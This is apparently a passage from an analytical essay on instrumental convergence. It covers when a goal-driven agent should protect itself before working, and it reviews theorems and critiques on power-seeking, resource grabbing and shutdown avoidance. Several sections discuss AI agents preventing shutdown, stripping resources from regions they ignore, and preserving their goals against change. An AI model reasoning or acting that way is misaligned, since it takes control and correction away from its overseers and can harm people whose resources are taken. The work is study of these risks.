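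Improving productivity can also justify long delays. Since a steady goal is worth u/h, doubling its yearly yield is worth as much as halving the hazard. With a hazard of one in a million a year and no discounting, permanently 5% more productive machines would be worth a wait of up to 48,800 years. An agent that cares about the distant future might therefore spend millennia designing better paperclip machines before it made any paperclips.

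An optimiser that plans to complete both a protective step and an improvement before starting production should still protect first, because that also makes the work on the improvement safer. The exception is an opportunity that will disappear. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that star systems may be easy to defend, in which case the first groups to claim them could keep them indefinitely. An optimiser with rivals might therefore have to claim its share before dealing with a slow threat like meteorites.

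Maxipok would work well if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. It holds for an agent whose only goal is to keep a statue standing, because the statue either stands or doesn't. It also holds for a paperclip maximiser that has no rivals and keeps its goal, because if it survives, it will devote everything it can to paperclips. A maximiser with rivals might end up with any share of the available resources, and increasing that share could matter more than becoming slightly safer.

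Humanity fits the assumption much less well because it has no single fixed goal. A group that survives could use its resources for purposes that other groups consider worthless or terrible. People also disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety, and they may change their minds about what a good future is. For an optimiser with a fixed goal, there is a definite answer to whether a 1% lower risk is worth a 5% worse future, but for humanity the answer depends on whose values define "worse".

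Humanity can also pursue its purposes while it makes itself safer, since people can raise children, write music and enjoy their lives while some of them build telescopes.

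## When protection never gives way to the goal

The second half of the claim is that the agent gets to its goal later. The old proposal to secure the universe and then switch to one's real values has the same structure, and it doesn't specify when to switch. Critics doubted that an agent could ever be confident that no stronger opponent with different values remained. Without that confidence, it would go on securing the universe for ever. Others replied that people already combine protecting themselves with pursuing what they value. They look after their health but also take small risks, such as driving, to lead a more interesting life.

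An agent can also prepare for ever when it knows exactly how safe it is, provided that more preparation is always worthwhile. Suppose a man expects to play the board game go in a coffee shop for ever. He plays forty hours a week, each game takes 20 minutes, and he wins 60% of them. He gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. A professional offers him lessons for 50 points a week. He can't play during a week of lessons, but each week turns 1% of his defeats into wins. The first week loses him 74 points, including those he would have gained by playing, and afterwards earns him nearly one extra point a week. He recovers the loss in about a year and a half and continues to profit for ever. The same reasoning applies to every later week of lessons, although each loss takes longer to recover, so he keeps taking lessons and never returns to playing. If he had a 5% chance of dying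 each year, he would do best to stop the lessons after about three and a half years and start playing.

### Halving the hazard every year

Suppose an agent faces a hazard of 1% a year and can take any number of protective steps, each of which lasts one year and halves the remaining hazard. Each year of work on its goal produces the same value, but it can't work during a step. With no discounting, the condition for a single step allows a delay of up to 69 years for the first halving and 139 years for the second, and the limit keeps doubling with each further halving. Since every step takes only a year, taking another step is always better than starting work, and the case for it gets stronger as the agent gets safer.

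An agent that starts work at once can expect 100 years' worth of output. Ten years of protection raise this to about 100,000 years' worth, and twenty years raise it to about 100 million. An agent that protects itself for ever makes no paperclips at all. The hazards of all its steps add up to only 2%, so it has a 98% chance of surviving for ever.

A goal that the agent needs to achieve only once can have the same problem. With no discounting, halving the hazard is worth a delay of up to half the goal duration, so another round of protection is always worthwhile if the goal duration T is more than twice τ, the time each halving takes. A ten-minute errand is too short for this, so the agent would start it immediately. But if the goal is a statue that takes 300 years to carve, the agent never starts, unlike the agent that makes its 32 paperclips before it keeps checking them. Starting at once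 would give it a 5% chance of finishing, and starting after ten years of protection would give it a 97.7% chance. No amount of further protection can raise that above 98%, but the agent keeps postponing the statue to gain less than a third of a percentage point.

Several things can make the agent stop protecting and start working on its goal. Unless noted otherwise, the table gives the best number of one-year protection steps for a goal with a steady yearly value.

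| What limits the value of more protection | Years of protection before work starts |
|---|---|
| Discount rate of 5% a year | 1 |
| Discount rate of 1% a year | 6 |
| Discount rate of 0.1% a year | 13 |
| Discount rate of 0.0001% a year | 33 |
| No discounting, but the paperclips count only on a date a million years away | 33 |
| No discounting, but a hazard of one in a billion a year that nothing can reduce | 53 |
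| None of these | For ever |

With a discount rate δ, even a perfectly safe future is worth only u/δ. Once the remaining hazard is far below δ, halving it again adds little, while another year's delay still loses the same fraction of the total. The agent stops reducing the hazard when it falls below about 2δ². A hazard that nothing can reduce has the same effect as a discount rate of the same size. For the 300-year statue, a discount rate of 0.0001% a year makes the agent start carving after 21 years.

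These delays are very short compared with the futures they protect. The agent that can't get its annual risk below one in a billion waits 53 years and can then expect to work for about a billion years. The second half of the claim therefore holds if there is even a slight limit on the value of further safety. An agent that "hardly discounts" still reaches its goal much sooner than one that doesn't discount at all.

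A deadline guarantees that the agent will start, though perhaps late. The builder of the monument due in 1,000 years, which takes 100 years to build, could spend 900 years on protection but would then have to begin. An agent has another reason to start late if other agents might do the work. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, study "labour games", in which a group must perform an unpleasant action a certain number of times before time runs out. They found that a single agent tends to put the work off when it is in a group of agents whose inner workings it can't see. An agent that isn't sure how long its work will take should leave some time to spare.

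### How reliable these limits are

Protection usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, but this alone may not make the agent stop. If each halving takes twice as long as the one before, another is always worth making. But the agent runs a 1% risk during each one, so it will almost certainly be destroyed before it does any work. If each halving takes three times as long as the one before, the agent should stop after 11. These take about 89,000 years, which it has only an 18% chance of surviving, but on average this plan still produces 370 times as much as starting work at once.

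*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a coin-tossing game in which the player can quit and keep its winnings or toss again. If tails comes up on the kth toss, the player loses all its winnings and a further k. A player that never quits is certain to lose, even though a careless calculation gives its strategy an infinite expected value. In another example, an agent can tap a reservoir or maintain it at a loss for another step. An agent with an infinite horizon keeps maintaining the reservoir and never taps it, so it ends up worse off than if it had done nothing. A paperclip agent that melted down its existing stock to build telescopes would be in the same position.

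A hazard that nothing can reduce stops the agent from protecting itself indefinitely only if the agent is certain that such a hazard exists. Suppose the agent in the table believes there is one chance in a trillion that its hazard can keep halving for ever. After 53 years, if the hazard can fall no further, the agent loses about one year's output by taking another step. If the hazard can keep halving, the step doubles an expected output of nearly 10¹⁸ years' worth. Weighted by its one-in-a-trillion chance, that gain is about 880,000 years' worth, so the agent takes the step, and the expected gain from the next one is twice as large. A discount rate or a due date is more reliable because it is part of the goal and doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its surroundings.

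Discounting may not end the delay, because the benefit of waiting can grow faster than the discount rate. If an agent's machines multiply at 10% a year and it discounts at 5%, it gains about 5% by postponing production for another year. Without a deadline, it would build machines for ever. Distance eventually limits growth, which solves this problem. If the agent's territory grew as the cube of time and it had to finish expanding before it could start production, it should switch after 3/δ years, where δ is the annual discount rate. That is 60 years at 5% and three million years at 0.0001%.

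The agent could also alternate between protection and work, spending one year in every ten on protection and the other nine on paperclips. The hazards under this plan add up to 11% over all time, so the agent has a 90% chance of surviving for ever. The plan's expected output is infinite, which is more than that of any plan that protects for a fixed period and then stops. An agent with a steady goal can therefore continue protection for ever without putting off its work for ever. Alternating doesn't help with the statue, because every year of carving still goes better after one more year of protection.

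### Agents with no last day

The mathematics of endless postponement predates the discussion of paperclips. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* has a passage headed "Immortal agents are lazy", about an agent that can take l days off after √l consecutive days of work and gets reward only on its days off. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for the first 10 and rest for the other 100. If it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. The longer its life, the later the holiday starts, and an agent with no last day works for ever and gets no reward. It could have been on holiday for two-thirds of all days by repeatedly working for two days and taking four off.

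Hutter was unsure how much this matters. He thought it might be enough to give the agent a finite lifetime that is very large but simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16) steps, a number with 19,729 digits. But an agent with that lifetime would work for 2^32,768 steps before its first day off, so to anyone watching, it would seem never to take one. He also suspected that an infinite lifetime causes no trouble in worlds where events far apart in time are only weakly related. He had no proof of this, and the meteorite example isn't such a world, because the agent's only reason to build a telescope now is what it will do in the distant future.

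*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) reduces the problem to one decision, when to act. An agent gets nothing until it acts, and if it first acts in step k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 in step 2 and 99/100 in step 100. An agent with a known lifetime waits until its last step. An agent with an infinite lifetime never acts and gets nothing, although it could have got a reward as close to 1 as it liked. In a similar puzzle from philosophy, an immortal person has a bottle of wine that improves every day. There is no best day to open it, but never opening it is the worst plan.

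Endless postponement can occur even when there is a limit on how good the outcome can be. The reward in Hutter's example can never exceed 1, and neither can the chance of finishing the statue. In both cases, every start date has a slightly better one after it, so the optimiser has no highest-scoring plan to pick.

The agent could instead accept a plan that comes close enough. For the statue, 12 years of protection bring the chance of success within a tenth of a percentage point of the limit. This is sensible, but the margin is arbitrary, and an agent with a smaller margin would do slightly better by its own measure. The agent could also toss a coin every year to decide whether to start, which is a stranger solution. For the goal with a steady yearly value, the expected output is then infinite, because each extra year of protection is half as likely but doubles the output. Yet the agent has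 a 97% chance of starting within five years, in which case it can expect at most about 3,100 years' worth of output. A coin that made it wait longer would have the same infinite expected value.

### The button that nobody presses

Waiting can last forever even when it brings no benefit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a case, the procrastination paradox, in 2013. An endless line of agents, one for each day, has a button that any of them can press without penalty. Each agent scores 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 if nobody does. Every agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

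Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Because it trusts tomorrow's agent to prove only true things, it concludes that the button will be pressed and leaves it alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Unlike the halving model, this one has a best plan, since pressing the button today gives every agent up to now the full score. The agents miss this plan because each relies on a later agent to press the button. A paperclip agent that builds a series of improved successors could fail in the same way, with each agent leaving the next to start production.

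The trouble comes from how much the agents trust one another's proofs. A consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons only by formal proof can't fully trust a successor that uses the same system. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff got round this with an endless series of different theories, each proving that everything the next one proves is true. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that these theories never contradict themselves but do prove some false statements, and a false statement like "Somebody will press the button" is the kind that causes the paradox.

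Fallenstein and Paul Christiano constructed another endless series, in which every theory proves only true statements. The drawback is that each theory proves only that the next one is consistent. If an agent knows this much about its successor, it can believe a proof that the successor will never do a certain thing, provided that each day's behaviour can be checked, because a single lapse would contradict the proof. But it can't believe a proof that the successor will eventually do something, because a day without it wouldn't contradict the proof. So the agent could trust its successor never to abandon the paperclips, but couldn't trust it to begin making them.

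*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* offers another way out: assume that whatever you don't do now, you will never do. In its example, a sender has to pass one bit along a line that may lose messages. It sends the bit in each round unless it believes that the receiver would eventually learn it anyway. If the sender assumes that not sending the bit now means never sending it, it sends the bit in every round.

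The assumption works for the button and for washing the dishes, but it is too strong for an agent that has a good reason to wait. In the halving model, it would leave the agent to choose between starting at once and never starting. The agent would start at once and expect 100 years' worth of output, when it could have expected about 100,000 years' worth by spending ten years on protection first.

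### Other ways to score an endless future

Some proposed repairs change how the agent adds up its rewards. One is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite future. The average is finite even when the total isn't, so the agent can rank two paperclips a year above one. But Hutter points out that no finite number of steps affects an infinite average. A plan that wastes the first million years and then does everything right has the same average as one that does so from the start.

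In the halving model, this indifference again leads the agent to keep postponing production. Any constant hazard, however small, eventually destroys the agent, so every plan that protects for a while and then stops has an average of zero, the same as never starting production. The plan that spends one year in ten on protection has an average of 0.81 years' output per year. Spending another year on protection before making the first paperclip would improve the agent's chance of surviving for ever, and the delay itself would not lower the average. The same is true of every further year.

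A refinement, the differential gain, adds up how far a plan's rewards exceed the long-run average, so a wasted million years counts against the plan. Its standard version assumes that the agent can always return to its recurring situations. Hutter objects that in the real world, somebody who loses an arm can't get it back. An agent destroyed by a meteorite can't return either. Where the assumption fails, the sum may also keep swinging without settling on a value.

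Economists often use an overtaking criterion instead, under which one plan beats another if, after some date, its running total is always higher. This correctly ranks never starting below every plan that starts, because any plan that starts eventually has the higher total. It still doesn't give the agent a best plan. In the halving model, protecting for eleven years eventually overtakes protecting for ten, twelve eventually overtakes eleven, and so on.

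Overtaking also leaves some plans unranked. In one of Hutter's examples, rewards of 1 and 0 alternate in runs that double in length. An agent could earn those rewards by working for one year, resting for two, working for four, resting for eight, and so on. The share of its life spent working, and so its average reward, keeps swinging between one-third and two-thirds without ever settling. Its total reward therefore repeatedly rises above and falls below that of an agent that works every other year, so neither plan overtakes the other.

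The usual alternative is exponential discounting, which gives the agent a best plan as long as rewards don't grow too fast. Hutter objects that somebody has to choose the rate, and any choice builds in a time scale. Every rate makes the agent too short-sighted for some tasks, and letting the rate approach zero can bring back the very poor behaviour of the agent with no last day. In the halving model, the choice seems to matter less for protection than his objection might imply. Cutting the discount rate from 1% to 0.0001% a year makes the agent ten thousand times more patient but delays its work by only 27 years.

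### Plans that change as the date approaches

An agent with a very short horizon can also postpone its goal for ever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the current step and the next one. It can collect only one reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after that, and so on. It decides to wait one step for the 2/3. When that step comes, the 3/4 is only one step away, so it waits again, and it never collects anything. An agent that discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, waits two steps and collects 3/4. With a factor of 0.999, it waits thirty steps and collects 31/32.

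The short-sighted agent fails because its horizon moves forward over time, so at each step it prefers a plan that it will reject at the next. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids such changes of mind in every environment only if the relative weights it gives to future dates stay the same as it ages. If the weights depend only on how far away a date is, only exponential discounting meets this condition. The early LessWrong comment that anyone who discounts must do so exponentially is right in that case.

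But an agent can also assign weights to the dates themselves. An agent that counts everything up to a fixed date and nothing afterwards passes the test, which is another advantage of a due date. An agent that gives year k of its life a weight of 1/k² also passes. Hutter notes that this agent looks further ahead as it ages, with a horizon roughly equal to its age. In the halving model it would eventually start work, because the hazard left to remove shrinks much faster than the loss from waiting another year.

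Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, ask what would happen if an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, discounted the near future more steeply than the far future, as people often do. In their example, an agent divides the value of a payment by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, a payment of 16 due on Tuesday is worth 8 to the agent and a payment of 30 due on Wednesday is worth 10, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the first payment is worth 16 and the second only 15, so it takes the 16. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports that this kind of discounting made a simulated agent procrastinate.

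If an agent needs protection, such discounting threatens the first half of the claim more than the second, because the agent may keep putting protection off, as the painter does with her roof. Suppose an agent counts this year in full and every later year at half weight, and that a protective step loses one year's output but gains 1.5 years' worth in later years. Taking the step now loses 1 and gains 0.75, so the agent refuses. Taking it next year loses 0.5 and gains 0.75, so the agent plans to do that. Every year it makes the same plan and goes on making paperclips. It would put off the goal instead if the goal, like the statue, required centuries of work before any reward.

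An agent that knows it will change its mind can take this into account when it plans. Lattimore and Hutter suggest treating its later selves as other players in a game, each with its own preferences. For the agent that looks only two steps ahead, the game has exactly two stable solutions, in which the agent is willing to collect its reward either at every odd step or at every even step. The agent stops waiting in both solutions, because a self that refuses now would have to wait until a step too far ahead for it to count. But the solutions give different rewards, and it isn't clear how the selves would agree on one. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to avoid such preferences.

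Software might also rewrite its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy propose a formula that fixes the weight given to each future date at the moment of the change, so that later selves keep to the earlier self's plan. They list reasons why an AI might not use it. Its designers might have blocked such changes, or it might find it easier to restrict what its later self can do. It might also delay the change, because the expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach with every nanosecond the AI doesn't spend seizing them.

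An agent that makes a new plan at every moment can keep postponing its goal even without discounting or an endless future. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot on a small grid with two almost equally good routes to its destination. If committing to a route carries a small penalty, doing nothing for one more moment can look slightly better each time the robot plans, so it stays where it is. Requiring it to finish at least one step before reconsidering would get it moving. An agent that reviews its defences every year could similarly decide in advance how many protective steps to take, then start work on its goal even if another step looks worthwhile.

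## How many goals make survival worth protecting

The calculations so far started from a known goal, such as a stock of paperclips or a statue. Instrumental convergence would allow a broader prediction that doesn't depend on knowing the agent's goal. If all we know about an agent is that it plans well, how confident should we be that it would protect itself, and that it would do so first? Several researchers have used mathematical models to study whether such an agent would protect itself, but their results provide limited evidence about whether it would do so first.

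### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, each of which has a state at every time step. At each step, an agent divides its pool of resources among the regions, then chooses an action in each one. Some actions require particular resources, and actions can consume or produce resources. When the agent halts, each region gets a score that depends only on its final state, and the agent's utility is the sum of these scores. The agent knows exactly how the universe works and follows the plan that gives the highest utility.

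The main theorem concerns a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for such a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and yields extra, such as building solar panels that produce more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. An agent that cares slightly about the region will still do this if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

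Their example is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent values only region A, which contains four 0s, and that region B also has four bits. Using A alone, the agent can burn two bits to flip the other two, leaving two 1s. If it burns all of B instead, it can flip all four bits in A. Anybody living in B would lose everything, even though harming them isn't one of the agent's goals. Giving B a small weight in the agent's score wouldn't preserve B, because the agent would then burn or set to 1 all but at most one of its bits.

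Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent might not leave the Earth alone even though space contains far more energy. They point out that the agent could take both, and that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, classes their result as a premise about how an agent trades its values off against one another. An agent that cares enough about the people in a region will not strip it of resources, and the theorem gives no reason to think that agents will care too little.

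The model supports Omohundro's argument about resources better than his argument about survival. Nothing in it can destroy the agent, which stands outside all the regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this makes self-preservation "somewhat awkward" to analyse, and suggest representing death by having certain states of a region remove all the agent's useful actions. Suppose a meteorite would remove those actions at step ten. If the agent's work takes six steps, it can finish, halt and collect its full score without deflecting the meteorite. If the work takes twelve steps, the agent has to deflect the meteorite, but doing so at step nine is as good as at step one.

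The agent has this freedom because only the final state counts, so it loses nothing by delaying. It has to acquire resources before taking the actions that need them, but it only has to put protection in place before the threat arrives.

### Left, right or shut down

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead used Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits. The left exit leads to a room with two positions. The agent can stay in only one of them indefinitely, or keep moving between the two. The right exit leads to a similar room where it can stay in either position. The third exit leads to permanent shutdown. Once the agent takes an exit, it can't return to the junction. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number at every step it spends there, multiplied by the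 discount factor γ once for each step of delay.

Turner and colleagues proved that "most" reward functions favour going right over going left. "Most" here means that if we assign any list of rewards to the states in every possible order, at least as many assignments make right strictly better as make left strictly better. This way of counting reward functions doesn't show which ones engineers will choose or training will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments may be more likely than others in practice.

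The proof relies on a symmetry between the two rooms. The right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room, so whatever the agent can do on the left, it could do on the right if the two rooms swapped rewards. Every assignment of rewards that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right. The right-hand room also has an extra option, so more assignments favour right than left. This argument works for every discount factor from 0 to 1, but it requires the agent's options after each choice to match closely, and they do so in few realistic environments.

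A looser match is enough when γ equals 1, which Turner and colleagues treat as maximising the average reward over an endless future. Only the states in which the agent can end up then matter, not the route it takes. Shutdown offers one such state and staying on offers several, so most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads straight to one "game over" screen, while dodging it keeps thousands of other endings available. Some of those are later "game over" screens, so for some reward functions the best play is to dodge the ghost and lose later.

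Suppose the reward in each state of the junction example is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With γ close to 0, only the next state counts, so each exit has a one-in-three chance of being best. At γ = 1, the chance of being best is 47% for right, 29% for left and 24% for shutdown. The chance that the agent should stay on rises from 67% to 76%. The effect is modest because the agent has few places to go. If it could settle in any of a hundred states, including shutdown, shutdown would be best only 1% of the time.

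Between these extremes, the discount factor γ determines how far the agent will go to reach something better than shutdown. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.6 a step in shutdown and 0.9 a step in the best room, but can only reach that room through a corridor with no reward. The agent should accept a corridor of up to 3 steps if γ is 0.9, 40 steps if it is 0.99, and 405 if it is 0.999. At γ = 1 it should accept a corridor of any finite length.

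Turner and colleagues also define an agent's power in a state s, as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best plan starting from s, R(s) is the reward in s, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is an average over reward functions. With random rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A position in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Turner and colleagues proved that power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is just below 1. They left the matching result for which actions are best to future work. Turner's dissertation (2022) extended the theorems from perfect planners to a wide range of other ways of making decisions.

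None of this shows that protection comes before work on the goal. The theorem for γ = 1 describes where agents tend to end up, not how they get there, as Turner and colleagues stress. They also give an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. The theorem is most informative about irreversible choices. Whether to build a telescope before or after the first paperclip isn't such a choice, because both orders can lead to the same factory with the same telescope.

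The agent in this example can choose to avoid shutdown, whereas a meteorite may arrive whatever the agent does. The theorem is strongest at γ = 1, where a partial shield against any constant hazard is worthless because every plan still ends in destruction and so has the same long-run average.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we should expect from a superintelligent agent if we know nothing about its desires. Gallow represents the agent's desires by assigning a number to each way the world might turn out, and draws these numbers at random under three conditions: every world has the same expected number, numbers above and below that average are equally likely, and how much the agent likes some worlds gives no information about how much it likes the others.

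Under these conditions, given any two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. If some set of desires favours building a shield, then reflecting the value it assigns to each outcome around the average produces an equally likely set that favours not building it. This holds however much safer the shield would make the agent, because the agent is as likely to prefer a world without itself as one with itself.

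The choice between protecting first and starting at once illustrates this. If a year of work, a year of protection and a year after the agent's destruction are given independent random values between 0 and 1, exactly half of all draws favour protecting first, whatever the hazard rates, the length of the protection step and the discount rate. Suppose we then keep only the draws in which a year of work is worth more than a year after destruction. If a one-year protection step cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.1% and there is almost no discounting, more than 99.9% of the remaining draws favour protecting first, so nearly all the uncertainty was about whether the agent preferred working to being destroyed.

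The claim about meteorites avoids that uncertainty because it specifies an agent with a distant goal and a target that has to last. Gallow's result counts against the claim that intelligence alone, without any information about goals, makes self-protection likely, but not against the claim about this specific agent.

One reply to Gallow is that we shouldn't look for instrumental goals in a single, isolated decision, because they are about getting into a better position for later. This is a fair objection to the start of Gallow's argument, but the same result holds when the agent chooses between complete plans for many steps. The assumption that each world's number is drawn independently seems more questionable. An agent that wants paperclips likes a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million and one. Independent draws don't connect the numbers of similar worlds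 in this way, so hardly any of the desires they produce are about a target in the sense used here.

Gallow does find three weaker tendencies. The first is that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to many worlds gets an average of their values, and averages tend to be less extreme, so the act is less likely to rank highest or lowest. Suppose one act leads to a known world and two others are coin-tosses between two worlds each, with all the values drawn from the same bell curve. The predictable act is best 37% of the time and each coin-toss 32%. But a dangerous act can leave as little to chance as a safe one. If survival and destruction each lead to a single world, an act with a 90% chance of survival leaves exactly as much to chance as one with a 10% chance.

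The agent also tends to choose acts that may give it more choices later. In Gallow's example, it can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes and nothing else to consider, it should wait on the first day 90% of the time, because the first prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best. This is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow shows that the tendency to keep options open can work against survival. In another example, the agent can either accept a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and face the same choice again if it survives. Only one plan is to take the safe option immediately, while many involve playing at least one round, so an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play.

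Gallow's last tendency is to keep one's present desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires now would make it certain to choose the first. Keeping its desires gets it the better of two worlds by its present standards, while changing them gets it one particular world. If the values of these worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two-thirds of the time.

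Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, but few try to become one because of the time and the risk of failure. An agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by improving itself first. τ measures this loss, which doesn't depend on desires being drawn at random. The objection therefore also applies to agents with known goals, and the formulas for the longest delay worth accepting are a way to answer it case by case.

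### What else the agent wants

The philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote *High risk, low reward*, published two papers in June 2026 about the premises missing from such arguments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) starts with the same point, that an agent may not pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. To show that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity, one would have to show that their desire for power would outweigh everything else they care about.

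How far this point applies to protection against meteorites depends on the method. An agent can watch the sky without robbing anyone, so concern for other people gives it little reason not to. But the delay may do more harm to its other goals. Suppose an agent cares about its stock of paperclips in a million years and about looking after a patient who will live for another 30 years. A ten-year defence project would take a third of the patient's remaining time and raise the stock's chance of surviving from 37% to 61%. If the agent doesn't discount the future or do both jobs at once, it should protect first only if the paperclips make up more than about 58% of its total concern. We therefore can't predict what this agent will do from its distant goal alone.

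Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the case for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The definition of an optimiser provides one, since an action promotes the optimiser's goal by raising the expected score. Agents that don't choose by expected score would need a different account.

Thorstad has two objections to Turner's way of counting. The first is that the count depends on how the modeller describes the options. A modeller could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either engineers can easily keep AI agents out of trouble this way, or a sensible agent would see that the states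 in Dreamland are all much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

This is a strong objection to predictions based on the number of available states. It is weaker against the idea that an agent would protect itself, because an agent in Dreamland is still running and choosing. If it valued counting sheep for the next million years, it would have a reason to protect Dreamland from meteorites.

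His other objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its rewards. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, swapping the numbers describes a person who would rather rob her. That doesn't mean the first person was lucky to avoid becoming a robber, since upbringing and experience don't produce values by shuffling them. Turner's theorems don't model training, so we can't use them to judge how easily an agent could have ended up with different rewards.

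In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that does account for training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed perfectly in the situations it met during training. For any such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is another, equally likely, that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If γ is high enough, shutdown is the wrong choice under this second function. More such states provide more of these alternatives, so the chance that the agent accepts shutdown can become arbitrarily small.

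The requirement for a high γ fits the claim that patient agents have more reason to survive. But the assumption about training is hard to believe. Thorstad points out that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. His reply doesn't settle whether real training makes goals that survival helps with more or less likely. Training an agent to finish long tasks might produce goals for which survival is more useful than it would be for goals picked at random.

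The same paper discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its off-button, leave the button alone or press it. Under six assumptions, the agent prevents the press whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if it stays on to the one it expects if it is switched off. Thorstad contrasts this with his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request to shut down can be evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent may also care about respecting such requests. Neither reason applies to an approaching asteroid, which is neither a request nor evidence that the agent ought to stop. An agent could therefore let people switch it off and still defend itself against everything else.

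Some designs would remove an agent's interest in survival more directly. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer game lets it collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent picks one of the two lengths at random and collects as many coins as it can in that time. It would choose the longer game only half the time, however many coins that game offered. Thorstad objects that this could make such agents much less useful.

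A neutral agent would see no benefit in a shield that only lengthened its own life. It might still protect its target if doing so improved the result for a given lifespan.

### Keeping the goal long enough to reach it

An agent that spends fifty years on protection before it starts making paperclips has to want paperclips the whole time. Southan, Ward and Semler argue against Bostrom in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, the ability to choose suitable means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

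Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. According to the argument, she was never irrational, because there was no moment when she had a goal and failed to take the means to it. The conclusion is only that an AI agent would not be instrumentally irrational if it dropped its goals, not that it will drop them.

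The most direct reply is that Marian went wrong on the first day. When she decided not to press the button, she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. Keeping the goal was a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and make an exception when the necessary means is keeping the goal itself, because someone who gives up a goal no longer has it to fail at. But a person can be irrational before they fail. Somebody who throws away the only key to a safe makes a mistake at that moment, even if they won't need to open the safe until next week.

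Other critics replied that the answer depends on how the agent scores the future. It might judge every future year by its present goal, or each year by the goal it will have then. Suppose it will make ten paperclips today and can then either remain a paperclip maker or become a cake maker. If it counts only today's output, the two options are equal. If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it should keep its goal. If it judges tomorrow by tomorrow's goal, and cakes are easier to make, it may prefer to become a cake maker. Under this last rule, it would do best to adopt a goal that the world already satisfies, which would require no paperclips and little planning.

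An optimiser, as defined here, has a fixed measure of value, so it judges all future years by its present goal. The timing argument therefore gives it no reason to abandon that goal. The argument does show that the fixed measure is an assumption about the agent, which doesn't follow from its being intelligent or good at choosing means. One of the critics suggested that AI systems might have such preferences anyway, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. That is a claim about how people will build AI, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

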